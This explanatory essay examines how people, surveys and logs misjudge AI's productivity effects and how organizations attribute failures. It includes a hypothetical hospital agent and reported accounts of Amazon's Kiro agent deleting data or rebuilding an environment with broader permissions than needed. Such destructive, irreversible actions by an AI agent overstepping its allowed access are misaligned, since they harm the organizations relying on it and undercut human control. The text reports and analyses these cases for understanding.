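Many more studies compare what programmers say with computer records of their work, usually counts of code changes or pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for review). *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, reports that results based on perceptions are more positive than those based on objective measures and statistical tests. People may overestimate their gains, or the objective measures may miss some real gains, and individual studies often don't rule out either explanation.

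In the *Dear Diary* trial, for example, average agreement that AI coding tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51 among engineers who received Copilot, but Butler and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on any of the logged measures, such as code changes, pull requests or time spent in the programming environment. The engineers may have overrated the tool, but the trial's design made this hard to establish. Of the 106 people in the final analysis, 42 were already using Copilot and belonged to neither randomized group. About a quarter of the control group tried AI anyway, and about a quarter of the treatment group never used it. The researchers calculated that the trial had only 6% statistical power to detect a change in the amount of code. They reported ample power for pull requests, where the estimated difference was close to zero. But a tool can be useful for finding information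 or drafting comments without producing more pull requests in three weeks.

A longer study in the Norwegian public sector found a similar gap between perceived productivity and measured activity. *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 26,317 code changes made over two years at NAV IT, the technology department of a large public agency. Developers felt more productive after adopting Copilot, but the study found no statistically significant change in the number of code changes they made. The 25 Copilot users were more active than the 14 non-users, but they had also been more active before they got Copilot. A manager who used the logs only to compare the two groups could therefore have credited Copilot with a difference that already existed.

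Sometimes perceptions and logs agree. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said AI tools had raised their productivity. In separate logs, the number of characters typed grew by 587 a month for AI users and 75 a month for non-users. The logs support the developers' view that productivity rose, but they are weaker evidence of how much it rose, because more typing is not always more useful work, and people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, as they did at NAV IT.

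In one experiment, programmers underestimated how much time Copilot saved them. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and randomly gave some of them Copilot. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a saving of 55.8%. When asked how much Copilot had helped, the programmers gave an average estimate of 35%. The paper compares the two percentages directly, but if the programmers meant that they had worked 35% faster, they thought they had saved only 26% of the time, which would make the underestimate larger.

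The control group had never used Copilot for the task and had only watched a one-minute demonstration, but they also estimated an average gain of 35%. An hour of using Copilot apparently affected the average estimate no more than the short video did. This fits the folk-theory account, in which people answer from a general idea of what such a tool ought to do. But the matching averages could be a coincidence, and only 35 people in each group completed the task and the survey.

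Microsoft and GitHub, which sells Copilot, employed three of the four researchers, and the 55.8% figure became a popular source for such general ideas. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, calls it the most repeated productivity number in the material it covers. Every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain, and the largest peer-reviewed field experiment found one about half as large. A deployer that bases its expectations on the vendor's best-known experiment may therefore start with a figure that was accurate for one short exercise but is too high for its own work.

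### Search advertising at eBay

A large company has analysts and far better records than a freelancer's memory, but these help only if the records allow the right comparison. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) showed this with experiments on the ads that the online marketplace eBay bought on search engines. All three researchers worked for eBay's research labs at the time. A company that buys such ads can follow each visitor from the click to the purchase and knows what each click cost, which in theory is all it needs to calculate the return.

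They first estimated the return conventionally, from the statistical relationship between ad spending and sales. The estimate was more than 4,100%, meaning each dollar spent on ads brought back that dollar and $41 more. Controlling for differences between times and places reduced the estimate to a little over 1,400%. They then ran an experiment in which eBay stopped bidding for 60 days on all search terms that did not contain its name, in a random set of areas with 30% of its US traffic. Comparing these areas with areas where eBay kept bidding gave an estimated return of −63%, so each dollar brought back 37 cents.

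The interval around that estimate runs from −124% to −3%, so the ads may have nearly paid for themselves, but every value in it is far below 1,400%. The experiment measured only short-term returns. The ads did bring in new customers and increase purchases by people who had bought only one or two items the year before, but most of the money went on clicks by frequent customers whose purchases did not depend on the ads.

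Another test shows the cause of the error. When somebody searches for "ebay shoes", eBay's ad may appear directly above a free link to eBay. The company stopped paying for ads on searches containing its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, and 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free links. eBay's records had correctly shown that these people clicked on an ad and then bought something, but could not show that the same people would have arrived anyway.

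Records from AI systems have the same gap. Suppose a bank's chatbot closes 10,000 customer inquiries a month without human help. If 7,000 of those customers would otherwise have found the answer on the bank's help page, the chatbot spared the bank's staff only 3,000 inquiries. The log will still show 10,000, and even a more detailed log won't record what those customers would have done without the chatbot.

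### What carries over to large deployers

Large deployers, like everyone else, cannot see what would have happened without the system, and some build the usual substitutes for that comparison into their procedures. Smith and colleagues note that the agencies running job-training programs officially measured their performance with before-and-after differences, much as participants did in their heads. Averaging many employees' answers does not remove a bias they share, and the 20% in the 2025 trial was already an average. Executives' answers about productivity and the staff surveys that AI companies use in risk decisions have the same problem.

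No single correction would make deployers' claims accurate, because the size of the error in one setting does not apply to others. Developers in METR's study overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points, while freelancers in Peng's study underestimated it by about 20, in different years, with different tools and on different work. The entrepreneurs in McKenzie's study were judging a one-off grant that could transform a small firm, whereas a new AI tool may change a bank's costs by a percent or two.

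It is unclear whether a large organization's claims would improve if someone more senior made them. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who might give more grounded answers about the value of employees' work than the employees themselves. This is reasonable but untested, and the 2025 trial gives some cause for doubt. The experts in economics and machine learning did not do the tasks and had a financial incentive to be accurate, yet their forecasts were further from the result than the developers' own. The experts were predicting, though, so a manager who has seen the finished work may do better.

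People in a large organization may not even agree on which outcome to judge. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied developers at the bank BNY Mellon and found conflicting views of how useful AI tools were. From interviews, they identified six factors relevant to productivity, some short-term and some long-term. One developer may report a gain because code appears sooner, while another reports a loss because the team understands less of it. Averaging their answers would not give an estimate of either effect.

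Many participants in these studies were wrong even though they were mostly answering researchers and had little to gain from a particular answer. A company that has told investors about its AI savings has the same trouble judging what would have happened without the system, and it also has a reason to prefer one answer.

A large deployer's main advantage is that it can often create the comparison it lacks by using a system in some places and not others. An entrepreneur with one firm either wins the grant or doesn't, but eBay could switch off its ads in some areas and leave them on in others. A hospital group with 20 emergency departments could introduce triage software in ten of them, chosen at random, and compare their average waits with those in the other ten before installing it there too. With so few departments, it could reliably detect only a fairly large difference.

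That opportunity shrinks once everyone has the system. METR's recruitment problems suggest that staff who depend on AI will resist giving it up for a test, and a hospital that believes its software saves lives may refuse to withdraw it from any patient. The hospital could still assign the next version at random. The comparison would show what the new version adds to the old one, but not how the hospital would have done without either.

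## What company surveys of AI effects measure

Few deployers assign AI systems at random, so most published figures on how AI affects companies come from surveys. Usually one manager answers for the whole firm. Even if that manager judged perfectly what would have happened without AI, the published figure would still depend on who was surveyed, how the questions defined AI and its effects, and which firms did not reply.

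### Who answers, and what that person can see

A company survey can measure managers' judgments only if the respondents really are managers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, cite research suggesting that impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of groups such as executives. Their own American data come from a panel run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which does not pay respondents and has its staff verify their identities.

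Surveys that reach the right people can still give different figures, all of them correct, because they count different things. Suppose nine companies with 10 employees each do not use AI, and a tenth with 910 employees does, although only 40% of its staff use it. A survey of firms will show that 10% use AI. Weighting the same answers by employment gives 91%, the share of the workforce whose employer uses AI. A survey of workers will show that 36% use it themselves.

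*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from late 2025 that differ in this way. The table adds an employment-weighted figure for the Census Bureau's survey, taken from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

| Survey | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau business survey | Firms that use AI | 18% |
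| The same survey, weighted by employment | Workforce at firms that use AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | Workforce at firms that use AI | 78% |

Allen thinks the surveys probably disagree mainly because they sample different respondents and count different units. But weighting the Census answers by employment closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the two business surveys (18% and 78%). Most of the gap presumably comes from something else, such as the wording, the respondent's position or which firms reply.

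The respondent's position matters because nobody sees all of a firm's AI use. A chief financial officer sees the invoices for AI subscriptions, but may not know that the sales team drafts its emails with a free chatbot. Early workplace surveys found a lot of AI use that managers or IT departments had not approved or did not know about. Allen doubts that such use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because so many executives now report that their firms use AI.

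Managers can also be wrong about things they are supposed to know. Mezias and Starbuck (2003), in *Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions*, found few studies that had tested how accurate managers' perceptions are, and those few indicated that they are often very inaccurate. A slide by Starbuck, *My own efforts to study the accuracy of perceptions*, gives results for executive MBA students. About 35% were very accurate, with errors below 11%. Another 35% gave figures 75% to 100% too low, and 24% gave figures 200% to 4,800% too high. People with more job experience were no more accurate.

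Such errors do not cancel out in an average, because an estimate of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any amount. Suppose the right answer is 10. Of ten managers, four say 10, four say 1 and two say 40. The average is 12.4, which is too high even though twice as many managers guessed too low as too high. Surveys of AI effects limit this problem by offering ranges, so that even a very high guess is recorded only as "more than 10%".

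At one very large firm in Starbuck's research, 40% to 80% of managers answered "I don't know", which is more useful than a guess. In the Census Bureau's survey, 10% to 11% of respondents gave that answer about AI use in late 2025.

This research predates modern AI. *Opening Pandora's Box* (Starbuck and Mezias, 1996) warned that the errors might come from the research methods rather than the managers. For instance, a manager who counts only domestic sales would look badly wrong when compared with a database that counts worldwide sales.

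### How the question defines AI use

Between September 2023 and October 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, it changed this phrase to "in any of its business functions". The share of businesses reporting AI use then rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). It stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

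A furniture maker that used AI only to write its advertisements could correctly answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Such firms are common. Bonney and colleagues found that 52% of businesses that used AI used it for sales and marketing, and that production was among the least common uses.

Real growth in AI use can explain very little of the seven-point jump. The before-and-after comparison covers only a month or two, and the rate had risen by only 3.9 points in the year to September 2025.

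The new wording raised reported AI use by different proportions in different industries, so researchers cannot convert old answers into new ones by multiplying them all by the same number. Allen reports an increase of 10.6 points (47%) in professional services and 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing, which implies that professional services went from about 23% to 33% and manufacturing from about 5% to 12%. Professional firms seemed nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to use AI under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new wording.

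Economists at the St. Louis Fed made a similar conversion using European data. The main European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. The share of European firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it for production. The economists applied this pattern to the American rate from early 2025 and predicted that 34% of American firms used AI for any purpose, twice the share the Census Bureau found when it asked the broader question. One likely reason for the gap is that a manager who doesn't think of the firm's speech-recognition software as AI may still tick it when it appears on a list.

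### Time periods, missing replies and welcome answers

A firm that uses AI only to prepare its annual accounts will usually answer no when asked whether it used AI in the past two weeks. Longer periods create a different ambiguity. Yotzov and colleagues asked how AI had affected firms over the past three years. If a system raised sales per employee by 3%, but only in the last six months, an executive could report 3%, the gain at the end, or 0.5%, the average over the three years.

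Survey results also depend on when the survey was taken. In Yotzov and colleagues' British data, the share of businesses using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% by the following winter. Two surveys taken a few months apart could therefore produce different results even if every answer in both was correct.

Only around 10% of the businesses surveyed answered the Census Bureau's detailed questions on AI between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses still replied, so the margin of error from sampling is small, but a large sample does not correct for differences between firms that reply and firms that don't. Suppose 18% of the firms that reply use AI. If firms with AI are twice as likely to reply as other firms, the true rate is about 10%, and if they are half as likely, it is about 31%.

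Statisticians can reweight the replies so that small firms or manufacturers count in proportion to their numbers in the economy, but this cannot correct for differences in enthusiasm about AI. Of two manufacturers with 50 employees each, the one whose owner is excited about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

Respondents may also give the answers they think others want to hear. Allen suggests that this pressure has changed direction. Soon after chatbots became popular, companies worried about data security, so managers may have preferred not to mention that their staff used them. More recently, senior leaders may have felt pressure to present AI as a way to make the company more efficient. If so, some of the measured growth in AI use could come from respondents becoming more willing to report it, though Allen says researchers still need to establish whether this bias is large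 enough to matter.

### The gap between 1.8% and 0.6%

Questions about AI's effects are harder to answer than questions about its use because respondents must estimate what would have happened without AI. Around the end of 2025, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 748 American financial executives such questions for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). The paper's May revision uses 734 responses and gives the same main results.

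The executives reported how their firm's use of AI had affected several outcomes over the previous 12 months, including output per worker, revenue and total employment. For each outcome they chose a range, such as an increase of 1 to 5%, and the economists converted each range to its midpoint. On average, executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025.

The economists then calculated a second figure from two of the same executive's other answers:

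implied gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

If an executive says that AI raised revenue by 3% and left employment unchanged, the implied gain in revenue per worker is 3%. If employment also rose by 3%, the implied gain is zero. The average implied gain for 2025 was 0.6%, a third of the gain that executives stated directly.

The March version's summary misleadingly calls the smaller figure "measured". The figure comes from a formula rather than company accounts, and both numbers in the formula are the executive's judgments about what AI caused. The comparison therefore tests whether executives' answers agree with one another. If an executive overestimates AI's effect on revenue, the implied gain will also be too high.

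Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delayed revenue and quality improvements that do not yet show up in sales. Staff may already work faster while the firm is still learning how to turn the saved time into products that customers pay for. As evidence, they note that the gain executives stated for 2025 is close to the implied gain they expected for 2026 in all four broad sectors studied. Economists documented similar delays with earlier technologies, including computers.

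The rival explanation is misperception, which METR's 2025 trial showed can be large enough to make a slowdown seem like a speedup. An executive might hear from enthusiastic staff that AI saves time and tick "increased somewhat" for output per worker, but answer more cautiously about revenue because that answer depends more on the accounts and less on impressions.

The match between 2025 and 2026 is not enough to show which explanation is right, because the 2026 figures were forecasts by the same people. Executives who overrate AI would probably also expect revenue to catch up. For 2026, they expected a 3.0% gain in output per worker, while their other answers implied 1.8%, so the gap stayed at 1.2 percentage points, the same as in 2025. Delay could still explain this, because further improvements in 2026 could again show up in revenue only later.

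Some of the gap may have more ordinary causes. If an accounting firm's staff prepare 3% more tax returns but the firm cuts its prices by 2%, revenue per worker rises only about 1%, and both figures are correct. The answer ranges could also widen small differences. If AI raised output per worker by 1.2% and revenue by 0.9%, an executive would tick "1 to 5%" for the first, which counts as 3%, and "little to no change" for the second, which counts as zero. Baslandze and colleagues still found a gap when they recalculated using the ends of each range instead of the midpoints, so this rounding is unlikely to explain all of it.

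Company accounts for 2026 and 2027 would help show whether the gains were slow to reach revenue or executives misjudged them. If revenue was delayed, firms that reported large gains for 2025 should later show faster growth in revenue per worker than similar firms that reported none. If executives were mistaken, the two groups should differ little. The comparison would have to adjust for how fast each firm was growing before it adopted AI, because successful firms may adopt it sooner.

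Records of physical output could give an answer earlier. The number of invoices processed or repairs completed per worker should rise as soon as staff work faster, even if customers haven't paid yet. The best evidence would come from firms that introduced AI in some randomly chosen teams before others, recorded each team's output, and also asked the executive to estimate the gain.

### Why nine in ten executives reported no effect

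Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said AI had not affected their firm's employment over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity.

| | Baslandze and colleagues | Yotzov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period asked about | Past 12 months | Past three years |
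| Measure of productivity | Output per worker; revenue change minus employment change | Sales per employee |
| Average gain so far | 1.8% stated; 0.6% implied | 0.29% |
| Expected gain | 3.0% stated; 1.8% implied, over 12 months | 1.4% over three years |

The two surveys' findings differ less than their headline figures do. In Baslandze and colleagues' *Internet Appendix* (2026), the median stated gain for 2025 is zero, so at least half of the executives reported no improvement even in output per worker. The implied gain was zero or negative for at least three-quarters of firms. The averages are positive because a minority of firms reported gains.

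The survey question probably helps explain why more executives didn't claim a benefit. Saving an hour does not by itself raise sales per employee. The firm must sell more or employ fewer people, and an executive can look up whether it did. The audience may also have mattered. An executive who tells investors that AI has achieved nothing may have to explain the money spent on it, whereas a central bank's survey staff have no obvious reason to prefer either answer.

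The effects may also have been small. Executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and American employees for about 1.8. Even if AI doubled an employee's speed during that time, it would save 1.8 hours, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week, and only part of this would turn into extra sales.

An answer of "no effect" can also be wrong. If a firm's sales per employee normally move by 5% from one year to the next, its chief executive can't detect a 1% contribution from AI. The executive could accurately say only that they detected no effect, which the survey would record as no effect. A chief executive may therefore overlook a real gain in the company's total even while individual programmers overestimate what AI does for them.

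Yotzov and colleagues have good evidence that their respondents know their own firms. British executives' answers about sales and employment closely match their companies' published accounts. Executives' forecasts are also informative, though far from exact. In one set of results, when one firm forecast sales growth 10 percentage points higher than another firm did, its sales grew about five points faster on average. These checks concern quantities that an executive can eventually observe. The developers in METR's study could also predict how long their tasks would take, but they still misjudged AI's effect on those times.

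Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times the gain they reported for the previous three, and to reduce employment by 0.7%. They may have been right to expect faster progress, since AI systems and their use were improving quickly. But executives' accuracy about ordinary sales growth is weak evidence that they can forecast the effects of a new technology.

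In a separate survey in December 2025, Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 American employees. They expected AI to raise employment at their firms by about 0.5% over three years and productivity by about 0.9%. American executives, the most suitable comparison, expected employment to fall by 1.2% and productivity to rise by 2.3%.

Executives and employees may each know something the other group does not. Executives decide how many people to hire. In a British follow-up question, those who expected AI to reduce employment thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which current staff would find harder to foresee than layoffs. Employees know how often the tools fail in daily use. Hope could also explain the pattern, since executives would welcome lower costs and employees would welcome secure jobs.

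The employees did not necessarily work for the executives' firms, which may explain some of the difference between their answers. The gap also does not show which group is right. For the past three years, employees reported the larger benefits, with moderately positive effects on both productivity and employment. All these answers are about a year old, so they are a poor guide to the effects of newer AI systems.

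### Minutes saved in the UK civil service

Asking staff how much time AI saves them avoids having to detect its effect in a company's total sales, but it doesn't show how they use that time. In late 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, for a three-month trial. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day.

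That is about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. Across 20,000 people, it equals the working time of more than 1,150 full-time staff. But the government could not have cut 1,150 posts without losing output, because the minutes were spread across thousands of jobs. The figure is based on users' own estimates of how long their work would have taken without Copilot.

The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own Copilot trial from the same period and found no robust evidence that time savings had improved productivity. It had collected little data on productivity, so this result does not rule out an improvement. An official who saves 26 minutes may answer more letters, check a briefing more carefully or go home on time. A count of letters would include only the extra letters, and a better briefing might not appear in any of the department's records.

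A randomized trial that counted and graded the letters would have helped the department find out, but asking users for a more precise estimate of the minutes saved would not have.

### Getting better answers

Surveys can reduce some of these errors at little expense by asking about specific, recent events. A hospital manager who is asked how much time triage software saved last year has to combine thousands of cases into one impression. A nurse who is asked about the last patient on yesterday's shift can say whether the software gave a score, whether she changed it and how long the assessment took. The survey should also collect these details from departments that do not use the software, for comparison.

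Researchers could ask several people in each firm about what each of them can see. The finance director can report revenue and spending on AI, the head of operations can report how many cases the staff handled, and employees can report how often they use the tools. Researchers could also ask all of them the same question about AI's effects. If the finance director reports a gain of 5% and the head of operations reports none, their disagreement shows that people at the firm don't know what the effect was. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do know, because colleagues may have heard the same presentation.

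Survey questions tied to records are harder to answer from a general impression. A survey that asks whether AI raised productivity could also ask when the firm introduced each system and in which departments, then request monthly output and staffing figures from before and after. Researchers could then compare departments that adopted AI at different times. Yotzov and colleagues already link British responses to company accounts, so they could check whether firms that report gains from AI also show faster growth in sales per employee. They would have to look at earlier years too, because more productive firms in their data were more likely to use AI in the first place.

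When a survey's wording changes, a random half of respondents can get the old question for a few months while the rest get the new one. The difference between the two halves' answers would measure the effect of the wording in each industry, with no need to guess at a conversion based on another country's firms.

The most informative addition to a company survey would be a *validated subsample*, a small group of respondents whose answers researchers check in depth against logs, accounts and, where possible, a randomized comparison. In a survey of 6,000 respondents, checking 100 would be expensive but feasible. Researchers should choose the 100 at random and include firms that reported no effect, because checking only the most impressive claims would show how often executives exaggerate but not how often they miss a real gain.

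## Deciding whether the system, a person or something else caused a failure

Survey questions about AI usually concern a firm's results over a year or more. After a failure, an organization has to explain a single event, and it can often choose among several true explanations.

Suppose a technician at our hypothetical hospital tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to "clear out the old triage records". The technician means the duplicates left over from a software change. The agent takes "old" to mean more than two years old and deletes the only copies of 40,000 records. It can do this because somebody gave it an administrator's account, although the job required access to only one folder. Nobody has to approve the deletion, and the hospital has no backup.

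Each of these conditions was necessary for the loss. A clearer instruction, an agent that asked what "old" meant, an account with narrower permissions, an approval step or a backup would each have saved the records. If the insurer asks for the cause, the hospital can truthfully answer either "user error" or "AI error".

Dividing the blame into percentages doesn't measure causation. Changing any one condition would have prevented the entire loss, so nothing in the chain of events makes the agent 40% of the cause. A figure like that expresses a view about who ought to have acted differently, and it may be a fair way to settle a lawsuit.

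A form that allows only one cause per incident can distort the totals. Suppose that in 100 incidents a human mistake was necessary in 80, an AI mistake in 60, and both in 40. The register will show 20 AI failures if staff record those 40 as user error, and 60 if they record them as AI failures.

### Two tests that can give different reports

An insurer could ask whether the loss would have happened without the AI, which lawyers call the but-for test, or whether the AI contributed to the loss. The second question can be made fairly exact. A factor contributed if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually occurred and were together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without that factor.

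| What happened at the hospital | Would the loss have happened without the AI? | Did the AI contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the records. A technician working by hand would have asked which ones to delete. | No | Yes |
| The agent deleted the records. A technician working by hand would have deleted the same ones. | Yes | Yes |
| The agent was idle. An employee deleted the records by mistake, using the administrator's account created for the agent. | No | Depends on what counts as the AI |

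The two tests conflict when a technician would have made the same mistake as the agent. The records would have been lost anyway, so a hospital applying the but-for test reports no AI-caused incident. Under the other test, the agent's command was a cause, because the command, the administrator's account and the missing backup were together enough to destroy the records, and without the command the other two were not. The technician's mistake never happened, so it cannot explain the loss.

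Even if the agent was idle, the but-for test counts the AI as a cause, because nobody would have created the account without it. Whether the AI contributed depends on whether the form refers to the agent's own actions or to the decision to install it. A hospital that wanted to keep AI out of its reports could apply whichever test excluded it, without stating anything false.

### The dispute over Kiro

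A real dispute in February 2026 was about much the same choice. In *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported for the Financial Times on a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 to a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to examine their spending on it. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also described an earlier disruption, which three of them linked to Amazon's AI assistant Q Developer.

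Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, no customer had asked about it, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

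The two accounts conflict less than the headlines did. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which concedes that they were involved. The newspaper's sources also described human failings, saying that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would. The dispute over the second event may also be partly about wording. Amazon first told the newspaper that both events were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the disruption stayed inside the company.

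Amazon mainly argued that a person could have made the same error. Gizmodo accepted this but pointed out that no person did. Amazon's argument shows that such failures can happen without AI, whereas the but-for test depends on what this engineer would have done that day without Kiro. If the engineer would have fixed a small problem without rebuilding the environment, Kiro was a necessary cause, even if other tools could have done the same damage.

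Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but a few incidents can hardly settle a question about rates. Suppose engineers make 100,000 changes by hand and cause ten outages, while an agent makes 5,000 changes and causes two. The agent's outage rate is four times as high, but an agent as safe as the engineers would still cause two or more outages in about 9% of batches of 5,000 changes. Amazon could therefore truthfully say it had seen no clear evidence of a difference even if its agent was several times as dangerous.

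After the December event, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Decoder argues that this is hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. The new requirement does suggest that Amazon saw a weakness in its procedures as well as in one engineer's conduct. But it is little evidence about Kiro's role, because a second reviewer could stop a bad change whether a person or an agent proposed it.

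AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never shared it publicly, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders could not see what the engineer had asked Kiro to do, whether Kiro had requested authorization, what the engineer had approved, or how Amazon had set the permissions. Logs could show all of this, but not what the engineer would have done without Kiro. Outsiders also had reason to be careful with both Amazon's account and its employees'. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, and some employees doubted the usefulness of AI tools while the company was tracking whether 80% of its developers used them every week.

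A second dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping website in one week. The longest lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting the document was prepared for. The Financial Times had seen both versions.

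Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI". In the same statement, it said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool was clearly a cause by the contribution test, and probably by the but-for test too, unless the engineer would have read the old wiki page and made the same mistake. Amazon's description makes sense only if "cause" means what it most needed to fix, which it identified as systems that let one engineer's error spread too far.

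The deletion is harder to interpret. Someone may have removed the phrase because it was wrong. Amazon says the incidents were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. Someone may also have removed it because it was embarrassing. A regulator who received only the final version would not have known to ask about the phrase.

### The outages of November 2026

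Sometimes outsiders have only the deployer's denial that AI caused a failure. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the companies and the government saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

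No insider account or internal document contradicted Microsoft, whereas both had contradicted Amazon. This slightly supports Microsoft's denial, since a company with many engineers might have struggled to keep an AI failure quiet. But nobody outside Microsoft had checked the denial against the company's logs, so the evidence for it is mostly Microsoft's word.

The NSA's outage resembles the case of the idle agent. The US director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to patch software flaws that AI had found. Without AI, the agency might not have been installing those patches that week, so AI may pass the but-for test. But the outage could have happened without any AI system malfunctioning, or even running at the agency. An incident register that included such cases as AI failures would soon fill up with ordinary maintenance problems.

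### Whether organizations favor themselves

Amazon's explanations protected a product it sells, and medical device makers face a similar temptation when they explain injuries to regulators. Management researchers have long studied whether companies explain events in their own favor, mostly by classifying the explanations in annual letters to shareholders. Bettman and Weitz (1983) found that companies generally take credit for good results and blame outside events for bad ones.

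*Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports* (Tsang, 2002) repeated the analysis on 208 annual reports that Singapore companies published in 1985 and 1994, and found the same pattern. *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance* (Clapham and Schwenk, 1991) found it among public utilities. The pattern therefore appears in different countries, decades and industries.

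Researchers disagree about the reason. Staw, MacKechnie and Puffer (1983), in *The justification of organizational performance*, presented evidence that companies were managing their image. Another explanation is that managers sincerely see events this way because of the information they have. Bettman and Weitz's data did not clearly favor either explanation, while Tsang's somewhat favored the second.

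Managers may also be right. Suppose a retailer opens ten stores after careful planning. Eight do well, largely because the plan was sound. One fails because of a flood, and another because the town's main factory closes. In an honest letter to shareholders, the managers would credit themselves for the eight successes and outside events for the two failures, and a researcher would classify the letter as self-serving. Managers choose plans they expect to work, so success often comes from the plan and failure from something the plan left out. To show bias, a researcher would need an independent account of why each store succeeded or failed, and the letters do not contain one.

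Companies sometimes blame themselves rather than outside events. Salancik and Meindl (1984) studied chief executives' explanations of company performance over 18 years. Managers of firms with unstable performance claimed responsibility for both good and bad outcomes more often than managers of stable firms, and they seemed reluctant to blame poor results on events beyond their control. Salancik and Meindl think these managers lacked real control and wanted to look as if they had it. If so, a company may accept blame for the sake of its image.

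It is therefore hard to predict whether an organization will tend to blame an AI system or a person. A hospital that bought its triage software can treat the software as an outside cause, and may blame it too readily to protect the nurses. A company that built the system, as Amazon did, has more to lose from blaming the product than from blaming an employee. In the terms of the shareholder studies, "user error" was an internal cause, because the user worked for Amazon.

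### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes a kind of misattribution that harms the employee. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system and the organization behind it. The nurse who accepted the triage software's low score could be blamed in this way.

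Elish's two main cases are the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open. A control panel light showed only that the controls had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died.

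In both cases people took over from machines that gave them poor information, but the cases are less convincing as evidence that people absorbed blame that belonged elsewhere. The operators and pilots made mistakes, and different actions could have prevented much or all of the harm. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island called operator action the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident, but it also faulted the operators' training, their procedures and the design of the control room. French investigators also examined the pilots' training and the aircraft's warnings. Elish's idea fits the public accounts that reduced these accidents to human error better than it fits the investigations. The British Post Office's prosecution of branch managers over shortfalls shown by its faulty Horizon accounting system is a clearer example of people taking the blame for a system's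 failure.

Two cases chosen to illustrate an idea also can't show how common it is. A better test would start with a random sample of failures involving automated systems. One group of reviewers would record whom the organization blamed. Another group, without seeing that record, would rate how much control the operator had. If moral crumple zones are common, operators with little control should still receive much of the blame.

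### When doctors blamed a drug that patients never took

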